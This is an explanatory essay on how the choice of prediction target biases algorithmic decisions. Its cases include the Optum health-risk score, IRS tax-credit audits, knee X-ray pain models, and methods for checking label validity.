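Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of the largest of these tools. They obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether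 the program would help.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending for the following year. Cost stood in for need, as in the invented example of a perfect cost model. Nobody knows real patients' true level of need, so the researchers measured illness in several ways. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at blood pressure and at laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anemia. Test results depend less on how often a patient sees a doctor than diagnosis counts do, though someone still has to order the tests.

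At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker on all the other measures at the same score, including systolic blood pressure, which was 5.7 mmHg higher, and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, which was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier clinical studies that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

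They then ran the same comparison on spending. A score *R* is calibrated across two groups for an outcome *Y* if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white],

which means that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. When *Y* is spending, this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When *Y* is the number of chronic conditions, the equation fails.

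Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Comparing average spending would have hidden this, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

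Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They could not separate these causes with their data, but the effect on the score is the same whatever the cause.

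The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation of how many Black patients the program was missing. The researchers compared white patients just above a given cutoff with Black patients just below it. Whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, continuing until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model would need to predict in advance, so no hospital could have achieved this result by changing its software.

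### Three models, three targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to find out what actually changing the target would do. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, using the same inputs and again leaving out race. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

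| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The gain is smaller than the simulation's 46.5% might suggest, but a hospital could achieve it with data it already holds.

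The group that the chronic-conditions model selects accounts for about a quarter less of total spending, so a hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would be worse off with it. But the models are almost equal at finding avoidable costs (18.7% and 18.2%). A reviewer who judged them on that outcome alone would see little reason to prefer either, although the two models would send quite different people to the program.

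Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the program was partly meant to save money. They also cite evidence that such programs do not lower spending overall. The programs mainly prevent medical crises but raise spending on primary care and help at home. This is a reason to predict avoidable cost or illness instead.

Neither alternative is certain to be better. Ideally, a hospital would choose the patients the program would help most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. If an extra nurse can't help some very sick patients, a hospital that uses a model to predict illness will also choose some of the wrong people. Testing this would require comparing how similar patients fare with and without the program.

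#### Whether doctors corrected the score

Doctors' review did little to offset the choice of target. They reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile, so they could in principle have noticed sick patients with low scores. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference is not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%. Enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so doctors were not entirely free to choose.

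#### The manufacturer's replication

The researchers had no contact with the software's manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer next tried a compromise target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers then began an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a future version.

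The replication makes it unlikely that the hospital was a special case. The problem probably extends to other products, since the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. More than four years after the study, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, though he did not name or count them.

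The study does not show who at the manufacturer chose cost, or whether anyone there argued for something else.

### New York's letter and UnitedHealth's reply

The journal article did not name the software, but reporters identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which is part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. On October 25, 2019, the day after the study came out, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, Linda Lacewell, and the state's health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to investigate immediately and either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

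The regulators based their demand on the algorithm's effects. They wrote that no healthcare or insurance entity may use or promote an algorithm with "a discriminatory effect" (MLex, *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased*, 2019), and they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). They also identified the target as the cause, writing that by "relying on historic spending" the algorithm favored white patients who had had better access to care.

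UnitedHealth responded to the study in a public statement, saying the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

UnitedHealth and the regulators were both right, because they were answering different questions. UnitedHealth was defending the model's accuracy in predicting spending, while the regulators were asking who received care. In the calibration equation, *Y* would be spending for UnitedHealth and illness for the regulators. Even perfect predictions of cost, as in the invented example, would not have answered the regulators' question.

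The company had a better argument when it said that hospitals should not have relied so heavily on the score. It described the score as one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, similarly asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people had used it, and noted that the study covered only one medical center. The manufacturer's national replication partly addresses her concern because it found the same gap in the scores, but it did not cover how other hospitals used them. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile were selected automatically, and doctors' judgment made little difference for those below it.

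A hospital can allow for a score's limits only if it knows what the score measures. Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many developers were claiming their cost models predicted "health risks" or "health needs", and that they should not be able to. Under such a rule, UnitedHealth could still sell a cost model, but a hospital looking for its sickest patients would have a reason to hesitate to buy it.

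The New York letter was the first step in an investigation, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review. Neither department appears to have published an outcome, so it is unclear whether UnitedHealth ever had to justify cost as a target, or whether the regulators would have accepted accuracy as a defense.

### Which tax returns the IRS audits

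The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar choice when it decides whom to audit. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which about 19% of taxpayers claimed in 2014, is a payment through the tax system to people with low or moderate earnings. Some claimants ask for too much, for example by listing a child who does not meet the rules. Others hide income, which can both lower their taxes and raise their credit. A model that predicts excessive credits will rank these taxpayers differently from one that predicts all unpaid tax.

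Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, analyzed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year. Their team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury Department. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though its selection process does not use race.

#### Measuring a gap without data on race

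The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race. For each return, the researchers calculated a probability, *b*, that the main filer was Black, using the filer's first name, surname and neighborhood. They then measured the gap in two ways.

One method splits each filer between the groups, so that a person with *b* = 0.7 counts as 70% of a Black taxpayer and 30% of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same *b*. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates at different values of *b* and takes the slope as the gap, which gives 1.34 points. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher *b* face more audits, perhaps because they are poorer.

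Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race. Both conditions held in that group, so the true gap should lie between the two figures.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits people who claim it more often, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. In the researchers' main breakdown, about 70% of the gap comes from unequal audit rates among EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. The researchers therefore focused on EITC claimants. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants.

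#### Simulating other targets

Audit records are selective labels, like the celiac test results, because the IRS usually learns about errors only on the returns it audits. Each year it also audits a random sample of returns for research, checking them almost line by line, which partly solves this problem. With nearly 72,000 of these research audits from 2010 to 2014, the researchers could rank the returns of EITC claimants by any target and see which claimants would be audited. They kept the share of claimants audited at the actual rate, 1.45%.

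| Basis for choosing returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

If the IRS ranked returns by total unpaid tax, it would audit Black claimants less often than others. The rows for true amounts show what would happen if the agency knew in advance what every audit would find, so prediction errors cannot explain why the gap reverses when the target changes.

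This is because ranking returns by each target puts different mistakes at the top. When returns were ranked by their true amounts, 86% of those with the most unpaid tax had understated business income, compared with 27% of those with the most excess credits. Some people who understate business income earn well but hide so much that they appear to qualify for the EITC, and those who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. Excess credits mostly come from errors about children, which are more common on Black claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that family structure is part of the explanation. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Credits are also capped, at $6,143 for the EITC in 2014, but there is no limit on how much income someone can hide.

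The target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew excess credits perfectly, the difference in audit rates would be 1.08 percentage points, but the actual difference was 1.96. Prediction errors may account for much of the rest. For instance, birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack information about the father, which the IRS uses to check whether a child qualifies. Better prediction could therefore narrow the gap without changing the target, but on these figures more than half of it would remain.

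The evidence about the IRS is less direct than the evidence about the health score, because the agency keeps the details of its selection process secret. Elzayn and colleagues built their own models from largely the same data and did not publish a test of the agency's model with a new target. They inferred that the IRS was looking for excess credits because government documents describe its main EITC audit program that way, their simulated credit model produces almost the same racial gap as the actual audits, and the actual audits follow predicted excess credits much more closely than predicted total unpaid tax.

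#### Predicting any error or the size of the error

A tax agency can also choose between predicting whether a return contains any underpayment and predicting how much. Audits that leave the tax bill unchanged waste the agency's time and the taxpayer's, so an agency might try to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that end this way. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. An agency that wants few no-change audits will pick the first, while one that wants to recover the most money will pick the second, where it can expect $8,000 on average instead of $1,350.

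In an early version of the tax study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) reported that selecting audits to minimize the no-change rate tends to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. The summary of the 2024 version omits this finding. The later paper reports a narrower test comparing models that predict the dollar amount of excess credits with models that predict whether the excess passes a threshold. The choice between these models did not explain the racial gap in actual audits.

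The results are compatible. Hidden business income can be very large, so ignoring amounts could change the ranking a great deal when the target is all unpaid tax. It would matter less for credits, which are capped. However, the evidence that predicting an error's size instead of its presence makes a difference is more limited than the evidence about credits and total tax.

#### Why the IRS might prefer to look for excess credits

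The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail, and they cost about $23 each, compared with about $370 when the return has substantial business income. If the agency predicted total unpaid tax instead of excess credits, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of EITC audits would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional unpaid tax found would exceed the additional cost, but an agency with a fixed staff would probably have to audit fewer people.

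The researchers also trace the high audit rate for EITC returns to a 1997 agreement between the Clinton administration and House Republicans, which preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The federal budget office lists the EITC and two other credits as prone to improper payments, but Congress does not require the IRS to put excess credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The researchers call the priority a policy decision but do not identify the officials who made it.

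Total unpaid tax suits an agency that aims to collect what people owe, but it isn't clearly the right target. The government might also want to protect a benefit program from errors, deter cheating, or avoid troubling honest taxpayers, and each of these aims would favor a different ranking.

#### What the IRS acknowledged and changed

The IRS accepted the study's main findings in two letters from its commissioner, Werfel (2023). On May 15, 2023, four months after the early version came out, Werfel told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. He also wrote that staff were evaluating whether to select cases by "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", which would be a change of target.

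On September 18, Werfel told members of Congress that internal research had confirmed the general findings. He said the IRS would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency had already changed how its risk scoring used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways to select EITC cases.

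Fewer credit audits would reduce the number of people affected, and the new risk scoring was meant to improve accuracy, but neither step required the IRS to stop looking for excess credits. The two trials may have involved a different target, but Werfel did not say what the alternative methods were designed to find. By September 2023, the IRS had admitted the disparity and considered a broader target, but had not announced that it would adopt one.

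### Knee X-rays and patients' own reports of pain

A target can also be an expert's opinion. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and developers have trained models to reproduce those grades from X-rays. Such a model can at best detect what radiologists detect. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in the 1950s in white British populations.

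Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. This may be because stress or other circumstances outside the knee make their pain worse, or because the grade misses a problem inside the knee, and the two causes need different treatment.

In 2021, five researchers, two of whom had worked on the health-score study, tested these explanations by changing the target. They trained a neural network to predict patients' pain in each knee, as reported on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The data came from a federally funded study of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They set aside 1,295 of these patients for the final test.

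The researchers still used the radiologists' opinion during training. The network also had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, which helped it learn medically relevant patterns. But the researchers chose among versions of the network by how well each one predicted pain.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients. Among patients whom radiologists graded the same, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and by education (30%, compared with 8%).

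This suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a physical cause that is visible on an X-ray. The network's only input was the image, so it could learn about pain only from image features that correlate with pain. Reported pain is therefore a less doubtful target than it may seem, even though it depends on mood, stress and how people answer questionnaires.

The main danger was that the network might recognize a patient's race from the X-ray and then predict more pain for Black patients. But its score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and it predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within each racial group.

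Changing the target helped even when the training set included no Black patients, but it helped much more with diverse data. After the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. It explained 4.9 times as much on average with training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

The choice of target could affect who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee is potentially eligible for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. When the radiologists' grade determined severity, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the network's score replaced it, with the same total number of knees counted as severely diseased, 22% qualified.

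This was a simulation on research data, and no hospital was using the network to choose patients. The researchers could not say what the network had detected in the knees, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. Most importantly, they had no data on whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from an operation. If the purpose is to choose people for surgery, the construct to measure is how much surgery would help them, and present pain is also a proxy for that.

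## How a choice of target can be checked, from theory and simulation

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure used in the health score and knee X-ray studies into instructions for organizations that build or buy predictive models.

### Four checks, in order

The *Playbook* calls the construct a score should measure the "ideal target" and the recorded variable the model predicts the "actual target". A reviewer finds the ideal target by asking staff what decision the score helps them make. Finding the actual target can be harder. In the *Playbook*'s main example, the head of a population health team describes the software as a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The reviewer learns from the developer's promotional materials that it predicts medical spending over the next year.

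One step in checking a target is to list the recorded outcomes that could stand for the intended goal. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index to decide who is seen first. The index combines a nurse's judgment with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. A hospital working with Obermeyer and colleagues worried that resource use depends partly on race and insurance, so emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. Data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and other outcomes in the hospital's records.

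To compare groups at equal scores, the reviewer sorts people into score bands, such as tenths, and plots each group's average for the candidate outcome in each band. The 2019 health-score study found a gap between the groups' lines for chronic conditions. The reviewer should repeat the plot with several outcomes, because each has its own flaws. Which comparison matters most also depends on the decision the score is used for. In triage, a needless quick assessment does little harm but a missed emergency may be fatal, so the team looked mainly at missed cases. The existing index caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

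The developer retrains the model on a better outcome and redraws the plot. If the records contain no better outcome, the organization can collect or buy data, or stop using the model.

Only the last two checks can be left to software, and they depend on someone having done the first two. A reviewer without data can still start by considering whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, which is the first question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues applied the checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Although the hypothetical hospital in their exercise only wanted to reduce readmissions, they had concerns about the target of all four models, because readmission measures how much care people use, not how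 much they need.

### Seven kinds of validity, applied to teachers' scores

The plot of groups at equal scores tests for only one way a target can fail. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven types, and one of their examples helps show how they differ. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Suppose a district wanted to predict which job applicants would become effective teachers and chose this rating as the target.

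| Type of validity | What the reviewer asks | Value-added ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A respected teacher with over 26 years' experience got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It counts only test scores, and adds up the effects of present and past teachers |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | One teacher got a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
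| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Ratings are consistently lower in schools with more poor or non-white students |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that it was not built from? | The district could check whether highly rated teachers' students graduate more often |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | The district could check whether ratings rise during teachers' first years |
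| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Some schools manipulated their ratings, and some teachers taught to the test |

The two checks that the district could run are illustrations. The other entries come from Jacobs and Wallach, although they discuss the pattern across schools as a consequence of using the ratings. They accept that better teachers might avoid those schools but think it far more likely that the ratings reflect social inequality. The cases of the two individual teachers come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Two cases cannot show how often the ratings are wrong. To find that out, a district would need to compare all its teachers' ratings across years and with principals' reviews.

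Face validity is the easiest type to satisfy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a statistical test, because it can reject a measure but not confirm one. Medical cost, for example, looks like a plausible measure of need, but that does not show it is a valid one.

A reviewer can test discriminant validity numerically by checking whether a score predicts outcomes that belong to the intended construct better than outcomes that belong to a different one. For a score meant to measure need, this might mean comparing how well it predicts illness with how well it predicts spending. Researchers have traditionally compared the correlations without any agreed threshold for failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns the comparison into a formal hypothesis test, designed so that a model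 that lacks discriminant validity is likely to fail. To use the test, someone still has to decide which outcomes belong to which construct.

### When an extra input makes decisions worse

The *Playbook* advises organizations to concentrate on the target and worry less about the inputs, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. That is good advice for an organization that can change the target. But some inputs make a biased target more harmful, so an organization that is stuck with its target may still be able to limit the harm through its choice of inputs.

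Developers usually give a model every input they have, on the theory that useful ones improve its predictions and useless ones do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail when the label is biased. Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as whether a person commits a crime, and *Y′* the proxy, such as whether police arrest that person. A small model predicts *Y′* from inputs *X*. A larger one also uses an extra input, *Z*. The small model is more accurate about *Y* if

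E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)] have opposite signs,

or if the first of these is zero. In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, *Z* goes with more of the proxy but with less of the true outcome, or the reverse. The result measures accuracy by mean squared error and assumes that *Z* enters the larger model linearly and changes its predictions.

An invented example shows how the signs can differ. In each of two neighborhoods, half the people have an 80% chance of committing an offense in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 80% of offenders in the first neighborhood and 40% in the second. The example compares two people, one from each neighborhood, neither of whom was arrested last year.

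| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of offending this year | 38% | 46% |
| Chance of arrest this year | 30% | 18% |

If two people both have clean records, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood is less likely to offend, because a clean record is better evidence of good behavior where police catch most offenders. That person is also more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests will therefore rank the two in the wrong order of risk of offending if it uses their neighborhoods, and will score them the same if it uses only their records.

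An input can do harm even when the signs agree. If the larger model gives *Z* a weight of *c*, it follows from the theorem in the paper that adding *Z* changes the squared error on *Y* by

*c*² E[Var(*Z* | *X*)] − 2*c* E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)].

Since *c* E[Var(*Z* | *X*)] equals E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)], adding an input that is positively related to both the truth and the proxy makes the model worse whenever the input's covariance with the truth is less than half its covariance with the proxy. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to add more inputs generally holds.

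Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Their small model predicted future arrests from age and number of past arrests, and their larger one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody had a record of who offended, so the researchers simulated offending many times, varying the relationship between arrest in such a district and offending among people of the same age and arrest history. The small model predicted offending better when that relationship was negative, and the larger model did better when it was sufficiently positive. A reviewer could not tell from the arrest data which simulation was closest to reality, and would have to argue for one using other evidence, such as surveys about offending.

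Health records allowed a more direct test because they include a measure of illness. Using a synthetic version of the data from the 2019 health-score study, the researchers trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic variables. They then counted how many patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every program size, and it also selected more Black patients. This shows that a hospital with only a cost target could have improved its selection by leaving out both kinds of input, though not how much each contributed, because the researchers removed them together.

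The researchers prefer better labels where possible, even if only for a small sample. A sample too small to train a model can still show which inputs help to predict the true outcome.

### A screening test on 1,024 patient records

Retraining takes time and data, so a quick way to flag a doubtful target would be useful. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and tries to reconstruct it. Reconstruction error falls along a curve as the network trains on more patients, and AEquity uses the shape of that curve to estimate how many patients the network needs. The result is a base-2 logarithm, so an increase of 1 means twice as many patients.

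The researchers take people with the same label, such as "high cost", and calculate this value separately for each group. If the values differ a lot, the high-cost patients in one group are probably a different kind of patient from those in the other. Under AEquity, the preferred outcome is the one with the smallest difference.

To test AEquity, the researchers took 1,024 records from the health-score data, half from Black patients and half from white patients, and tried the three targets from the 2019 study. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 when total cost defined risk (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), or about 1.4 times as many patients. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost. For chronic conditions, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the difference was not significant. AEquity therefore identified the same target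 that Obermeyer and colleagues had judged least biased. Among low-risk patients, the difference was significant for all three targets, though it was again smallest for chronic conditions.

This is encouraging for such a small sample, but the researchers already knew the answer they hoped to find. AEquity also measures whether the selected patients in two groups resemble each other, not whether the target is valid. It could pass a target that misjudges both groups in the same way, or fail a sound one because illness takes different forms in the two groups.

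Another of the researchers' tests suggests that this second problem is real. Using national survey data, they found a smaller difference between Black and white people when the target was death within five years (0.60) than when it was death within one year (1.00), and they describe five-year mortality as the less biased label. But death is recorded about equally well over either period, so mislabeled cases are unlikely to explain the larger gap. An organization that needs to know who will die within a year would be wrong to switch targets for this reason. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when AEquity detects a distorted label, experts must still supply a better one.

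### Missing inputs and Amazon's hiring model

A disparity can also look like label bias when the labels are unbiased. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy that admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by adding about *b* points to men's scores and subtracting about *b* from women's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5.

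They first converted the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text, and trained models to predict the biased scores. The models never received gender as an input, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.6%. To measure bias, the researchers used a language model to swap the gender cues in each application, such as names and pronouns, and recorded how much the predicted score changed. Their formula for the result is

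bias = baseline bias + 2*b* × *d*,

where *d* is how much the swap changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. Here *d* was 0.91, so with *b* = 1 the biased labels add about 1.8 points to an application when it appears to come from a man. If the program admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women would fall to almost zero at *b* = 2.5.

The baseline, the bias that remains when the labels are correct, was −0.64 points (plus or minus 0.56), which is a bias against men. The researchers think this is because the embeddings missed some qualifications that admissions officers valued and that women had more often. When such a qualification is missing from a model's inputs, the model will use signs of gender in its place. When the researchers gave the model a broader set of inputs, including better information about applicants' past academic performance,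 the bias almost disappeared.

Isley and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened at Amazon, which built and later abandoned a model for screening job applicants. The model marked down résumés containing terms like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Isley and colleagues point out that it would probably have behaved similarly if its inputs had left out qualifications that matter for the job and are related to gender. To explain a penalty on women, those qualifications would have to be more common among the men who applied. They present no data from Amazon, so their explanation is possible but not established. People usually blame Amazon's past hiring, as Wang, Landers and colleagues do when they attribute the result to training data from a period when most applicants were men.

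Three kinds of evidence could separate the two causes.

- **Better inputs with the same labels.** If the penalty disappears when the developer adds the missing qualifications, the inputs were probably the cause. This was the researchers' approach with the admissions data.
- **Better labels with the same inputs.** The company could have reviewers re-rate a sample of past applicants without knowing their gender, and retrain the model on those ratings. A penalty that survives would point to the inputs.
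- **An experiment on the raters.** Researchers can send evaluators pairs of applications that differ only in signs of gender. If the evaluators score them differently, the labels are biased, whatever the model does with them.

The first test can mislead if the new inputs reflect the same prejudice as the labels. For instance, adding managers' comments might make the penalty on the word "women's" disappear because the managers already marked women down in those comments. Both causes can also be present at once.

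The researchers' own remedy is to restrict the inputs. With admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 items, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on each item. Models trained on these scores showed almost no bias in the gender-swap test, and at every level of *b* they selected the best and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods tested. They predicted the biased labels less accurately than the embedding models did, but predicted the original scores more accurately, as Zanger-Tishler's result would suggest.

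The comparison favors the rubric somewhat, because the same admissions office supplied both the rubric and the scores that counted as the truth. A rubric also does not protect against bias related to a factor it includes. When the researchers simulated labels that rewarded economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class fell as the reward grew.

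### What the checks cannot settle

All these methods require comparing a target with a better measure, and for many constructs nobody has recorded one that is clearly better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate crime, and Isley and colleagues had to assume that officers' scores were correct. Agreement between measures is useful evidence only if their errors have different sources. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, would probably agree with other scores based on arrests because they share the same flaw.

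Selective labels are a separate problem, which even a perfect measure would not solve, because outcomes are known only for the people who were selected. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, note that the online lender Upstart knows about defaults only among people who received loans, and that the hiring company HireVue trains its models on people whom employers hired. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%, but the rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 400 would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would have. More data on borrowers cannot narrow this range. To narrow it, the lender has to make an assumption about the people it rejected or lend to some of them.

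Decisions can distort outcomes even when everyone has a label. In one case, doctors were more likely to put patients with asthma in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk of readmission. A hospital model therefore learned to associate asthma with a lower risk.

One of the *Playbook*'s partners worked around selective labels when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. Many patients had never been tested, and a model trained on everyone would treat them as healthy. The partner trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. The kits are needed to check the predictions, because untested patients may differ from tested ones in ways the records do not show. To find out how many cases the model misses, the partner would also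 need to test some patients with low scores.

The remaining difficulty is disagreement about the aim. Clinics use models to predict which patients will miss an appointment. In the *Playbook*, the ideal target is a *voluntary* no-show, since people without transport miss appointments through no fault of their own. But a clinic that double-books slots needs to know who will be absent for any reason, and one that offers free rides needs to find the patients with transport problems, whom the *Playbook*'s target leaves out. A clinic can use data to see which patients each target would select, but data cannot determine which program it should run. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such disagreements openly as questions of values, because those most affected find it harder to take part when the debate is framed in mathematics.

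### Whether to predict at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that choosing a better target is enough. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including Upstart, HireVue, Allegheny County's hotline tool and Optum's health score. They describe seven flaws, find at least partial evidence of each in all eight, and conclude that such systems should be considered "illegitimate by default" unless the developer can justify them.

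Two of the flaws bear directly on targets. First, the target nearly always differs somewhat from the construct. This mismatch matters more here than in social science, because a lender or a court applies the proxy to one person at a time, while a researcher who uses a rough proxy to study a population may still get the average about right.

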